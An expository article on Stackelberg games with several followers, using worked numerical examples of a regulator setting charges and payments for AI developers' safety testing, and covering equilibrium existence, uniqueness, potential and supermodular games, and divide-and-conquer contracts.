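# Stackelberg games with several followers, and how far they describe the regulation of competing AI developers

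## The leader-follower game with several followers

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, first makes a choice it cannot take back, and the other players, the followers, see that choice and respond to it. Economists first used the model for firms that compete in one market, and researchers have since applied it to traffic planning, monetary policy, security and wildlife conservation. It also looks like a natural description of AI safety regulation, in which a government publishes a rule and competing AI developers decide how to respond.

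Suppose a regulator announces that AI developers should test every new system for 20 weeks before release, and that they will pay a fixed charge for each week they miss. Three developers then each decide how long to test, without seeing what the other two have decided. Testing stands here for safety effort in general, meaning the money, computing power or time a developer spends to make its systems less dangerous. Each developer has to weigh the charge against its losses from a late release, which depend on its rivals, since a delay loses fewer customers if everyone is late. The regulator has to anticipate these decisions when it sets the charge.

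### Origin

The model goes back to *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934) by the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, published in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). Economists of the time had a settled theory of markets with very many sellers and of markets with only one. Von Stackelberg studied the cases in between, especially the duopoly, a market with two sellers, which economists had argued about since Augustin Cournot's work of 1838. In von Stackelberg's version, one firm sets its quantity and the other adjusts. His German verb for what the second firm does is *sich richten*, which the economist Wassily Leontief translated as "to follow" and the 2011 translators as "to orientate oneself".

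A small example shows the leader's advantage. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. After seeing the leader sell q units, the follower maximizes its profit by selling (12 − q)/2. The leader anticipates this and sells 6, so the follower sells 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. If they had chosen simultaneously, each would have sold 4 and earned 16.

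Wako and Ohta recount in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations* that von Stackelberg did not expect such an arrangement to last, because the follower earns less and would sooner or later try to take the lead again. When both firms sell the leader's quantity of 6, the profit on each unit falls to zero. In his last chapter, von Stackelberg argued that economic policy should safeguard equilibrium in unstable markets, and ended with a model of the corporative markets of Fascism.

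A regulator has the first move by law, so developers cannot compete with it for that position. It also sells nothing, so its payoff can represent whatever it wants to achieve, such as fewer accidents.

### The game in symbols

The leader picks x. Followers 1 to n see x, and then each follower i picks yᵢ. The list of all the followers' choices is y = (y₁, …, yₙ), and y₋ᵢ is the same list without yᵢ. The leader's payoff is u₀(x, y), and follower i's payoff is uᵢ(x, y).

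A best response is the choice that gives a player most, given what all the others do. So yᵢ is a best response to x and y₋ᵢ if

uᵢ(x, yᵢ, y₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(x, zᵢ, y₋ᵢ) for every choice zᵢ open to follower i.

Once the leader has fixed x, the followers face a simultaneous game among themselves, the followers' game. A Nash equilibrium of that game is a list y in which the inequality holds for every follower at once: nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Let N(x) be the set of all such lists. If N(x) has exactly one member, call it y(x). A leader-follower equilibrium is then a choice x′, together with the response y(x′), such that

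u₀(x′, y(x′)) ≥ u₀(x, y(x)) for every choice x open to the leader.

*Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Niu, Wang and Ziani, 2025) gives the same two-stage definition in terms of costs to minimise. If N(x) has several members, the definition needs a further assumption about which one the followers play, such as the best for the leader (the optimistic solution) or the worst (the pessimistic solution).

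To solve the game, one works backwards: first find the followers' equilibrium for every possible x, then choose the x with the best consequences for the leader. Some invented numbers make the testing case definite. Let x be the charge for each missing week, in millions of dollars, and yᵢ the number of weeks that developer i tests. Developer i's payoff, also in millions, is

uᵢ = −x(20 − yᵢ) − ½yᵢ² + ¼yᵢ × (the other two developers' weeks, added together).

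The first term is the charge, and the second is the cost of testing and delay, which grows faster than the number of weeks. The last term reduces that cost when rivals wait too. The regulator values each week of testing at $1 million and spends ½x² on enforcement, so u₀ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ − ½x².

Differentiating uᵢ with respect to yᵢ and setting the result to zero gives developer i's best response:

yᵢ = x + ¼ × (the other two developers' weeks, added together).

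In equilibrium all three equations hold, so each developer must test for 2x weeks. The regulator therefore expects 6x weeks in total and maximises 6x − ½x². Its best charge is $6 million per missing week, and each developer then tests for 12 weeks.

### From one follower to several

With a single developer, the last term of the payoff drops out and the best response is y = x, so the regulator needs only that formula to predict what the developer will do. With three developers, each one's best response depends on what the other two do, so the regulator has to anticipate an equilibrium among them.

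Suppose the regulator treats the three developers as three separate cases and expects each to test for x weeks. It then maximises 3x − ½x² and sets the charge at $3 million. It expects three weeks of testing from each developer but gets six, and its payoff is 13.5 when it could have been 18. The regulator has overlooked that a charge works partly through each developer's rivals. If the charge rises by $1 million, each developer adds one week on its own account. Its two rivals' extra weeks then justify another half week, the half weeks justify a quarter, and so on, for a total of two weeks. The developers work through these steps in their reasoning before any of them acts, since each chooses only once.

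In general, the effect of a slightly higher x on the leader's payoff is

∂u₀/∂x + Σᵢ (∂u₀/∂yᵢ)(dyᵢ/dx),

the direct effect plus the effect through each follower's equilibrium response. In the example this comes to −x + 3 × 2, which is zero at x = 6. Niu and colleagues show what the responses dyᵢ/dx depend on: how each follower's incentives react to the leader's choice, and also how they react to every other follower's choice. The second part is a table with n rows and n columns, so three developers already give nine entries.

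Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *A Stackelberg solution for games with many players*, extended the model to many leaders and many followers, with a Nash equilibrium inside each group. *Stackelberg-Nash-Cournot Equilibria* covers the market version, in which one leading firm takes into account the joint reaction of N other firms.

In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that in two-player games the leader's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as those it would get in the simultaneous game. They also found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. One reason is that several followers play a game among themselves. The leader can always commit to the choice it would have made in the simultaneous game, but the followers may then settle on a different equilibrium from the one the leader had in mind.

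### Two kinds of spillover

A spillover is an effect of one developer's choice on another developer's payoff that the first neither pays for nor is paid for. Some spillovers change only a rival's payoff, while others also change which choice the rival prefers.

Suppose that longer testing by any one developer lowers the chance of an accident that would turn the public against AI products in general, and that each week of testing is worth $1 million to each of the other two developers. In the equilibrium above, where each developer tests for 12 weeks, each gains $24 million from the others' testing. A developer cannot change this amount through its own choices, so its best response is the same as before. The regulator can therefore ignore the effect when predicting behaviour, but not when judging whether developers test enough, because no developer takes into account the benefit to the others.

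In the original example, by contrast, a developer loses less from an extra week of testing when its rivals also test for longer, so it tests for longer too. A spillover can also have the opposite effect, for instance if a developer can copy the safety methods its rivals have paid for and so spends less on its own. Economists call efforts strategic complements when more effort by one player makes the others want to do more, and strategic substitutes when it makes them want to do less.

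If payoffs are smooth, derivatives show how one developer's choice affects another. If ∂uᵢ/∂yⱼ is not zero, developer j's choice affects developer i's payoff. If the cross-derivative ∂²uᵢ/∂yᵢ∂yⱼ is not zero, developer j's choice affects what developer i gains from one more unit of its own effort, and hence developer i's decision. In the example, the cross-derivative is 0 for the accident effect and ¼ for the delay effect. These cross-derivatives are the off-diagonal entries in the table that the regulator needs. If they are all zero, the problem separates into n problems with one follower each, and the regulator that set the charge at $3 million would have been right.

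### Simultaneous, successive and joint responses

The prediction of 12 weeks also depends on the followers choosing at the same time and separately. If the charge stays at $6 million but the developers decide one after another, each seeing the earlier decisions, the first tests for about 15.6 weeks, the second for 14.1 and the third for 13.4. The first developer acts as a leader to the other two, because it knows that they will test for longer if it does, which will reduce the cost of its own delay.

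If the three form a coalition and maximise their joint profit, they test for the full 20 weeks. In this example a delay hurts a developer only when its rivals delay less, so a common delay costs them nothing. Acting separately, they stop at 12 weeks and each pay $48 million in charges that the coalition would avoid. No developer can change this outcome alone, because if the other two tested for 20 weeks, the third would earn more by testing for 16.

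A coalition can also reduce testing. Suppose there is no delay effect, but each week of a developer's testing costs each rival $1 million by drawing customers to the safer product. This spillover doesn't change what developers choose separately, so each tests for x weeks. A coalition takes into account the $2 million that each week costs the other two members, so each member tests for x − 2 weeks.

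A correlated equilibrium lies between separate play and a full coalition. A common signal recommends a choice to each follower, and no follower gains by ignoring it. Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti (2016), in *Methods for Finding Leader-Follower Equilibria with Multiple Followers*, note that a computer can find the leader's best choice quickly if the followers play a correlated equilibrium, but probably no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation if they play a Nash equilibrium. In their tests on random games with four options per player, going from two followers to three multiplied the average computing time by about 155. These results cover payoffs of any shape, and regulators may face easier cases. When payoffs are smooth and the followers' game always has a single stable equilibrium, the number of steps in the method of Niu and colleagues grows only with the square of the number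 of followers.

### What the model assumes

The regulator in the example could rely on its calculation only because the example took the following for granted.

- The leader moves first and cannot go back on its choice. This is commitment in the strict sense: the followers know that the leader will not change the rule after they have acted. The regulator in the example would like to. Once the developers have tested for 12 weeks, dropping the charge would save it $18 million in enforcement and lose it nothing. Developers who expect that will not test at all.
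- The leader knows the followers' payoffs, including the effects they have on one another. In *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) the leader lacks this knowledge and learns from the followers' reactions over many rounds. But the followers there look only at the current round. A developer who held back on testing now in order to get a milder rule later would fall outside the model.
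- The followers see the rule before they choose, and they know what it requires. If they have to guess at x, they respond to the guess, and the leader loses the influence that came with moving first.
- The followers respond at once and separately. They do not wait for one another, and they make no agreements.
- The followers reach an equilibrium, and the leader can predict which. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria*, state openly what this usually involves: every follower knows the payoffs and the options of all the others, and either there is only one equilibrium or the followers choose the best or the worst one for the leader. Five years later Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico (2026), in *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization*, still described a single equilibrium as the typical assumption of methods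 for learning the leader's best choice. Where there are several, the leader has little reason to count on its favourite. As *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) points out, that equilibrium may leave every follower worse off than some other outcome would.

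## How followers respond to a rule and to one another

A regulator that works backwards has to know what the developers would do under every rule it considers. It can know this only if the developers' game has an equilibrium under each rule, and predicting their response is far easier if there is only one. It also helps to know which way the equilibrium moves when the regulator tightens the rule. Game theorists have found conditions for determining each of these things, and a small example illustrates most of them.

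### Three developers and a payment for safety

Three developers each choose how much safety effort to make. Developer i's effort is sᵢ, which cannot be negative, and mᵢ is the average effort of its two rivals. The regulator pays each developer t for every unit of effort. Developer i's payoff is

uᵢ = a·sᵢ + g·sᵢ·mᵢ − ½sᵢ² + t·sᵢ + e × (the other two developers' efforts, added together).

Here a is the value to a developer of a unit of its own effort, for instance because customers prefer a safer product, and ½sᵢ² is the cost of that effort. The number g measures how much the rivals' effort adds to the value of the developer's own. Efforts are strategic complements if g is positive and strategic substitutes if it is negative. Each unit of a rival's effort is also worth e to developer i, whatever developer i does. The 20-week testing rule leads to a game of the same form, with a = 0, g = ½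 and the charge x in place of t.

One more unit of effort changes the payoff by a + t + g·mᵢ − sᵢ. The developer's best response is the point where this reaches zero:

sᵢ = a + t + g·mᵢ.

If all three make the same effort s, then mᵢ is also s, and the equation gives

s = (a + t)/(1 − g).

This is the only equilibrium if g is between −1 and 1. Suppose a = 1 and the regulator wants an effort of 4 from each developer.

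| | Substitutes (g = −0.5) | No interaction (g = 0) | Complements (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort without a payment | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment per unit needed for an effort of 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total paid to the three developers | 60 | 36 | 12 |

With complements, the developers do more even before the regulator pays anything, and each unit of payment then adds two units of effort, through the same rounds of response as in the testing example. In general, the rounds add up to 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g). *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* (Golub, 2018) derives the same kind of sum for complements on any network, where a player may respond more strongly to some players than to others. Each term in that sum collects the effects that reach a player through chains of responses of a given length.

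When the developers' efforts are substitutes, each round of adjustment reverses the direction of the last. A payment of 5 would lead a developer to raise its effort from 0.67 to 5.67 if its rivals' efforts stayed the same. But if its rivals also rise to 5.67, its own best choice falls to 3.17. If they then come down to 3.17 as well, its best choice rises to 4.42. The adjustments keep shrinking, and effort converges to 4. The net increase is 3.33, so the developers' reactions to one another reduce the payment's effect by a third.

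The multiplier grows quickly as g approaches 1. Each unit of payment adds 10 units of effort if g = 0.9, and 20 if g = 0.95. Golub describes feedback as getting out of control in the limit, since even very long chains of responses still count.

The developers don't have to be alike for this to work. Let each have its own value aᵢ. Each developer's effort makes up half of the average that each of its two rivals faces, so adding the three best responses gives

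total effort = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + 3t)/(1 − g).

If the values are 0, 1 and 2 instead of 1 for everyone, the payments in the table still produce a total of 12, but the developers share it differently. Their efforts are 3, 4 and 5 without interaction, 3.2, 4 and 4.8 with complements, and 2.67, 4 and 5.33 with substitutes. The developer with the least interest in safety always has the most careful rivals. Their effort leads that developer to do more with complements and even less with substitutes.

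None of these results depend on e, because it drops out of the best response just as the accident effect did in the testing example. But e greatly affects payoffs. Suppose g = 0, e = 1.5 and there is no payment. Each developer then chooses an effort of 1 whatever the others do, so each has a payoff of 3.5. If all three made an effort of 4 instead, each would have a payoff of 8, the highest that any common level of effort can give them.

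### When an equilibrium exists

The standard existence theorem, which *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (2023) attributes to Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan, covers much more general games than this example. Here it requires three conditions. Each player's set of choices must be compact and convex, which, when the choice is a single number, means a range with no gaps that includes both end points. Payoffs must be continuous, so a tiny change in anyone's choice never makes a payoff jump. Each payoff must also be concave in the player's own choice, so an extra unit of effort is never worth more to the player than the unit before it.

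*Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) calls a game of this kind a concave game. It treats John Nash's original setting, in which players choose probabilities for a finite number of options, as a special case. The proof that an equilibrium exists maps each list of players' choices to the best responses to it. Under the three conditions, a fixed-point theorem shows that at least one list is a best response to itself, which makes it an equilibrium.

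In the example, if g is 1 or more and a + t is positive, rivals respond to any increase in effort with an increase at least as large. No equilibrium then exists unless effort has an upper limit, in which case all three developers end up at that limit.

A game can also lack an equilibrium when followers must choose among separate options instead of from a continuous range. Suppose each of three developers either builds a costly safety tool or does not. The first can copy the second's tool, the second can copy the third's, and the third can copy the first's. Each wants to build only if the rival it can copy has not built. No combination of choices is stable. If the first builds, the third does not, so the second builds, and the first would then rather copy the second. If the first does not build, the third does, so the second does not, and the first would then rather build because it has no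 tool to copy.

Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, shows how general this problem is. He considers players who each have two options and whose choices are strategic substitutes, and he links two players if one's choice affects the other's incentives. An equilibrium in definite choices is guaranteed only if the players can be split into two groups with links only between the groups. Three players who are all linked cannot be split this way, so an equilibrium is not guaranteed, though some games among them have one. The guarantee returns if the developers can also build part of a tool, provided their payoffs are continuous and concave.

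Concavity fails when effort is useful only in large amounts. If half a testing programme is worth nothing and a complete one is worth a lot, a developer's best response can jump from no testing to the full programme as its rivals' choices change. The three developers may then be no better off than with the tools, even though they could choose any amount of testing in between.

### When there is only one

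Uniqueness is harder to establish. *Methodologies for Analyzing Equilibria in Wireless Games* (2009) notes that few general results exist, and relies mainly on the theorem that Rosen (1965) proved in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*. Rosen's condition, known as diagonal strict concavity, concerns what each follower gains from a little more effort of its own. Let vᵢ(y) be this marginal gain, ∂uᵢ/∂yᵢ, when the followers' choices are y. The condition holds if there are positive weights rᵢ such that, for any two different lists of choices y and z,

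Σᵢ rᵢ(zᵢ − yᵢ)(vᵢ(z) − vᵢ(y)) < 0.

Roughly, if the followers move from y to z, further effort must on balance become less attractive to those who raised their effort and more attractive to those who lowered it.

To see why this rules out a second equilibrium, suppose that y and z were two different equilibria. At y, no follower gains by moving towards z, so (zᵢ − yᵢ)vᵢ(y) is zero or negative. At z, no follower gains by moving back towards y, so (zᵢ − yᵢ)vᵢ(z) is zero or positive. Subtracting the first from the second shows that no term in Rosen's sum is negative, which contradicts his condition. Researchers still use the theorem in this form. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) proves that there is exactly one equilibrium mainly by checking Rosen's condition with all the weights equal to 1.

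In the three-developer example, equal weights satisfy the condition exactly when g lies between −2 and 1. The upper limit comes from the case in which all three raise their effort by one unit. Each developer's marginal gain then falls by 1 because of its own increase and rises by g because of its rivals' increases, so g must be less than 1. The lower limit comes from the case in which one developer raises its effort by one unit and another lowers its effort by one unit. Each of these two has a rival that moved the other way, and if g is −2 or lower, the effect of the rival's change on its marginal gain cancels or outweighs the effect of its own.

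A simpler argument shows that there can't be more than one equilibrium in the narrower range from −1 to 1. In this range, a developer changes its effort by less than its rivals' average effort changes. If there were two equilibria, the developer whose effort differed most between them would have rivals whose average effort differed by even more. This is impossible because an average can't change by more than the largest change among the efforts it includes.

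The two ranges also differ in whether developers can find the equilibrium by trial. Suppose g = −1.5 and a + t = 5, so that the only equilibrium is an effort of 2 each. If everyone starts at 3 and chooses the best response each year to the others' efforts the year before, efforts go from 3 to 0.5, 4.25 and 0, then alternate between 5 and 0. Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, likewise found that conditions strong enough for a single equilibrium can be too weak for this kind of adjustment to converge. Rosen's model of adjustment does converge under his condition, because his players change their choices continuously instead of jumping to the best response. Developers who can work out the equilibrium in advance don't need to adjust, but a regulator that expects them to reach it by reacting to one another has to consider how they react and how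 fast.

Even when there is only one equilibrium, a small change in the rule could in principle move it a long way. Niu and colleagues exclude this by assuming strong monotonicity, a somewhat stricter version of Rosen's condition, in which the sum stays below zero by a margin that grows with the distance between y and z. The followers' efforts then change at most in proportion to the change in their incentives. A smaller margin allows a larger change, as the multiplier of 20 at g = 0.95 shows. The leader has a weaker guarantee when several equilibria exist. Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026), in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games*, show under general conditions that a slight change in the leader's choice creates no equilibrium far from all the old ones, but an old one may disappear.

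### Potential games

In some games, the followers behave as if they were all maximising one common function, called a potential. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1996. Whenever a player changes only its own choice, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. With smooth payoffs, a game has a potential if each pair of players affects each other's incentives equally, that is, if

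∂²uᵢ/∂yᵢ∂yⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂yⱼ∂yᵢ for every pair i and j.

In the three-developer example, both sides equal g/2. The potential is

P = (a + t)(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) − ½(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²) + (g/2)(s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃).

The derivative of P with respect to s₁ is a + t − s₁ + g·m₁, which is the first developer's marginal gain. When each developer maximises its own payoff, together they maximise P, although P is not the objective of any of them. P also differs from their joint payoff, which contains the last term of P twice, once for each member of a pair, and also contains e.

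An equilibrium can be found by maximising the potential P, since at a maximum no developer could gain from a change without raising P further. If P is strictly concave, there is only one equilibrium, and in the example this again requires g to lie between −2 and 1. Developers who respond one after another also cannot cycle, because every move that benefits the developer making it raises P. The endless swings between 5 and 0 occurred only because the developers all moved at once. If they instead take turns, with g = −1.5 and everyone starting at 3, the first moves to 0.5, the second to about 2.4 and the third to about 2.8, and further rounds bring all of them to 2.

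Raising the payment t cannot lower total effort at the maximum of the potential P, whether efforts are substitutes or complements. The payment enters P only as t multiplied by total effort, so raising t adds more to P for choices with a high total than for choices with a low one. But if efforts are substitutes, a developer that hardly cares about the payment will do less when the payment goes up, because its rivals are doing more.

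A potential requires players to influence one another equally, but a small developer may watch a large one closely while the large one ignores it. Parise and Ozdaglar show that unequal influence rules out a potential in games with linear best responses, unless changing the players' units can balance it. Changing the units cannot do so if one side has no influence on the other. Like Rosen, they analyse such games with conditions on the marginal gains, which do not require a potential.

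### What complements guarantee

A separate theory covers games with strategic complements, and it requires neither concave payoffs nor choice sets without gaps. Milgrom and Roberts (1990) developed it in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, building on earlier work by Donald Topkis and Xavier Vives. Their examples include arms races, bank runs and the adoption of new technology, such as a communication system that becomes more useful to join with each new user.

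A game is supermodular if more effort by one player never reduces what another gains from adding effort. If each player chooses several things at once, raising one of them must also never reduce what that player gains from raising another. This could fail for an AI developer that decides on both testing and security, for instance if both need the same staff.

A supermodular game always has a highest and a lowest equilibrium, which may be the same. If every player starts at maximum effort and repeatedly responds to the others, nobody can go up in the first round. After that, efforts keep falling or stay the same, because a player never responds to lower effort from rivals by doing more, and they settle at the highest equilibrium. Starting from minimum effort leads upwards to the lowest equilibrium in the same way. If the three developers with the safety tools wanted to build whenever the rival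 next to them did, there would be two equilibria, one in which all of them build and one in which none does.

The same procedure shows how the equilibria move when a new rule makes effort more worthwhile for each developer, given what its rivals do. Whether the procedure starts from the highest efforts or the lowest, every response is at least as high as under the old rule, so neither the highest nor the lowest equilibrium can fall. The regulator can conclude this without knowing the exact payoffs, as long as it knows that the efforts are complements and that the rule pushes every developer in the same direction. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, add that if the developers start from any equilibrium and adjust to the new rule by best responses, they reach an equilibrium with at least as much effort as before. Some equilibria between the highest and the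 lowest do fall when the incentive rises, but these are unstable, so developers who adjust in this way would move away from them.

Milgrom and Roberts also proved that all behaviour consistent with common reasoning about the game lies between the lowest and the highest equilibrium. The same holds in the long run for many kinds of learning, including learning from the whole history of play. The theory therefore predicts a single outcome if the two equilibria coincide, but excludes nothing if they lie at the two ends of the range of choices. Knowing the developers' starting point tightens the bounds. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) identifies the lowest and highest equilibria that players can reach from a given position.

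Although e does not affect which equilibria exist, it can determine which of them the developers prefer. If each developer's payoff rises with its rivals' effort, Milgrom and Roberts's results imply that all developers like the highest equilibrium best and the lowest least. If each developer's payoff falls with its rivals' effort, for example because safer rivals win over its customers, the order reverses.

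### What changes with substitutes

With two followers, measuring the second developer's choice as the effort it saves turns substitutes into complements. More effort by the first developer then goes together with more saving by the second, and the game has a highest and a lowest equilibrium in this new order. The conclusion about tighter rules does not carry over so easily, because a payment to both developers encourages effort by the first and discourages saving by the second, which pushes the two choices in opposite directions in that order.

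Relabelling does not work with three developers who all affect one another, because it has to reverse the order of choices for exactly one member of every pair. If it reverses the first developer's order and not the second's, the third has to differ from both, which is impossible because an order is either reversed or not. Neary proved that relabelling works only for networks that can be split into two groups with no links inside either group.

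If developers respond only to the total effort of their rivals, Vives and Vravosinos report that an equilibrium still exists as long as best responses fall when that total rises and the set of best responses has no sudden breaks. The equilibrium is unique if an extra unit of the rivals' total lowers a developer's effort by less than a unit. In the example, an extra unit of the total changes a developer's effort by g/2, so the limit is again g = −2. The result does not cover the three developers with the safety tools, because each responds to one particular rival.

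Real industries may not fit either class. Vives and Vravosinos cite evidence from Belgian manufacturing that large firms raise their prices when competitors do, but small firms do not. An industry with both kinds of firm has no single g. The sign can also change with the level of effort. Parise and Ozdaglar describe a model of races and tournaments in which players work harder as their rivals do, up to a point, and then become discouraged and ease off. If b is the highest possible effort and z is the rivals' average effort, the response grows in proportion to z(b − z), so it rises until z reaches half of b and then falls. In such a game, the players' reactions would multiply the effect of a payment when efforts are low and absorb part of it when efforts are high.

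## When one rule can lead to several outcomes

If safety efforts are strategic complements, the same rule can leave the developers with one equilibrium in which they all do a lot and another in which they all do little. A regulator that works backwards then has no single response to plan for. It can assume which equilibrium the developers will play, or pay to remove the equilibria it does not want. Economists who worked out the cheapest way to do this found that it usually means treating similar companies very differently.

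### The best case and the worst case

An optimistic leader assumes that, out of the set N(x) of equilibria open to the followers, they will play the one that suits it most, so it looks for

max over x of [ max over y in N(x) of u₀(x, y) ].

A pessimistic leader prepares for the member of N(x) that suits it least, and looks for

sup over x of [ min over y in N(x) of u₀(x, y) ].

The supremum, "sup", is the smallest upper bound on the payoff the leader can guarantee itself. It replaces a maximum because the leader can sometimes get as close to this bound as it likes without reaching it.

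Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi (2018) explain in *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* that the two values are the limits of the leader's possible payoff when the leader knows nothing about how the followers select an equilibrium. Neither formula predicts where the payoff will fall within that range.

Whether the leader is optimistic or pessimistic matters much less with one follower. A follower with several best responses earns the same from each, so it may as well pick the one the leader prefers. Several followers, however, can earn very different amounts in different equilibria. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* gives an example where the leader loses whatever its two followers earn. If the leader chooses 0, the followers have one equilibrium in which they earn 2 each and another in which they earn 3 each. If it chooses 1, they earn either 1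 each or 100 each. An optimistic leader chooses 1, hoping to lose only 2, but the followers would rather have 100 each, so it loses 200. A pessimistic leader chooses 0 and loses at most 6.

### Careful or fast

Three developers, A, B and C, each decide whether to build their next system carefully or fast. If m of a developer's two rivals are careful, it gains 4m − 6 by being careful rather than fast. A developer that is careful on its own loses 6, because customers go to its faster rivals. It loses 2 if one rival is also careful, and gains 2 if both are.

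If all three developers are careful, none wants to change, since each would lose 2 by being fast. If all three are fast, none wants to change either, since each would lose 6 by being careful. No other combination is stable, because when only one or two developers are careful, each of them would rather be fast.

In a third equilibrium, the developers choose at random. Each is careful with a probability of 75%, so each expects 1.5 careful rivals and is indifferent between the two options. This equilibrium is fragile, because a developer that thinks its rivals even slightly more likely to be careful will always be careful itself. The good outcome therefore requires confidence, since a developer should be careful only if it thinks each rival is at least 75% likely to be careful too.

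Suppose the regulator gains 10 for each careful developer and can pay developers to be careful. An optimistic regulator pays nothing and expects a payoff of 30. A pessimistic regulator sees that its payoff would be 0 if all three developers were fast, and calculates how much it would have to pay to rule out that outcome.

### The price of a guarantee

If the regulator pays every developer the same amount, it has to pay each more than 6, because otherwise a developer that expects its rivals to be fast still prefers to be fast. The total is just over 18, which leaves the regulator with a payoff of just under 12.

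The regulator can get the same guarantee for much less by paying A just over 6, B just over 2 and C nothing. A is then better off being careful whatever the others do. B can work this out, so it expects at least one careful rival, and just over 2 is enough to make being careful its better choice. C can work out both steps, so it expects two careful rivals and gains 2 by being careful too. All three are careful, the regulator pays just over 8 in total, and its payoff is just under 22.

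No cheaper set of payments gives the guarantee. To rule out the all-fast equilibrium, the regulator has to pay one developer more than 6, since no developer will otherwise be careful alone. If it pays only A, there is an equilibrium in which A is careful and B and C are fast, because B and C would each lose 2 by joining A. So it also has to pay B or C more than 2.

| Payments to A, B and C | Total if all are careful | Equilibria without random choices |
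|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | All careful; all fast |
| Just over 2 each | Just over 6 | All careful; all fast |
| Exactly 6, 2 and 0 | 8 | All careful; only A careful; all fast |
| Just over 6, just over 2, and 0 | Just over 8 | All careful |
| Just over 6 each | Just over 18 | All careful |

Unique implementation means designing a rule so that the only equilibrium is the outcome the leader wants. Economists call payments like those to A and B divide-and-conquer offers, because the leader wins over one follower at a time and uses each to persuade the next.

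If the regulator pays exactly 6 and 2, A is indifferent when its rivals are fast, so all-fast is still an equilibrium and the regulator's worst-case payoff is 0. The regulator can guarantee itself a payoff as close to 22 as it likes, such as 21.9 or 21.99, but not 22 itself, so no rule is optimal in the pessimistic problem.

Deepan and colleagues determine when this can happen. If the followers' game always has an equilibrium, payoffs are continuous and the choice sets include their end points, the optimistic problem has a solution. The pessimistic problem also requires that small changes in the rule, near the limiting rule, do not make any of the followers' equilibria vanish. This condition fails at payments of 6 and 2, where adding a cent to A's payment eliminates the all-fast equilibrium.

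A simple example in the paper shows that this condition is necessary even with one follower. In terms of payments, the leader offers a follower z for each unit of effort x, with both between 0 and 1, and the leader's own payoff is x − z. Any positive offer makes the follower choose x = 1, so the leader can get a payoff as close to 1 as it likes. At z = 0 the follower is indifferent, and in the worst case it does nothing, which drops the leader's payoff to 0. The paper also proves that such sudden drops are exceptional among all the games it considers. But a regulator that tries to pay as little as possible will tend to end up close to one, because the smallest payment that can change a developer's choice leaves the developer indifferent.

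In practice the regulator can add a small margin. Coniglio and colleagues do this in their method, which finds the limit value and then a choice for the leader that comes within a chosen amount of it. The margin also has to be large enough to sway developers who ignore small gains. If they ignore any gain below 0.5, the regulator has to offer A more than 6.5 and B more than 2.5, or just over 9 in total.

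A leader can lose far more than this when followers ignore small gains. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* describes two followers who each choose a number of 0 or more. Both earn a₁a₂/((1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)), where a₁ and a₂ are their choices. The only exact equilibrium is for both to choose 0. If both choose large numbers, they earn almost 1 each, but each could still gain a tiny amount by going higher, so this is not an exact equilibrium. A leader that counts only exact equilibria expects a payoff of 4. But if both followers choose 99, where neither could gain as much as 0.01 by changing, the same choice by the leader gives it only about 0.08. The paper therefore defines a robust leader as one that also guards against approximate equilibria, and considers the payoff it can guarantee as the gain that followers ignore shrinks to zero. In this example, that payoff is at most 1.

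### Contracts with many partners

In the literature on payments of this kind, the leader is usually a company. It may be a platform that wants users to join who each care how many others join, or an employer that wants effort from workers whose effort pays off only if their colleagues work too. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studied the general problem of one principal that makes separate contracts with N agents, each of whom is affected by the others' contracts. He found that when everyone can see the offers, the results are inefficient if the other agents' contracts affect what an agent gets by refusing. A regulator could well face this problem. If careful developers improve the reputation of the whole industry, each developer that signs up makes staying fast more attractive to the rest, so the regulator has to pay them more. A regulator that wants to limit its spending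 may therefore sign up fewer developers than would be best for everyone.

In that paper, the agents play the equilibrium the principal prefers. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, took the same model and removed the principal's ability to steer the agents to that equilibrium and its ability to offer them different contracts. In the careful-or-fast example, losing the first ability leaves the regulator 8 worse off, and losing the second as well leaves it worse off by another 10.

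*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2004) showed that agents who differ only slightly can receive very unequal payments. Suppose that A would lose 5.9 by being careful alone, B and C would each lose 6, and the three are otherwise identical. The regulator saves 0.1 by starting with A, so the cheapest scheme always pays A about 5.9, even though A has the least to lose, while one of the others gets about 2 and the last gets nothing.

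The order matters more when the developers differ more. Suppose everything at stake is twice as large for B as for A, and three times as large for C as for A. Approaching A first and B second then costs just over 6 + 4 = 10, while approaching C first and B second costs just over 18 + 4 = 22. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, proved a general version of this rule for games with a weighted potential. In these games, when a player changes its choice, its payoff changes by a fixed multiple of the change in a common function, and each player has its own multiple. The principal should approach the agents in increasing order of these multiples. When the agents form a network, their positions in it do not affect the order, although earlier work had suggested that a principal should favour agents with many connections.

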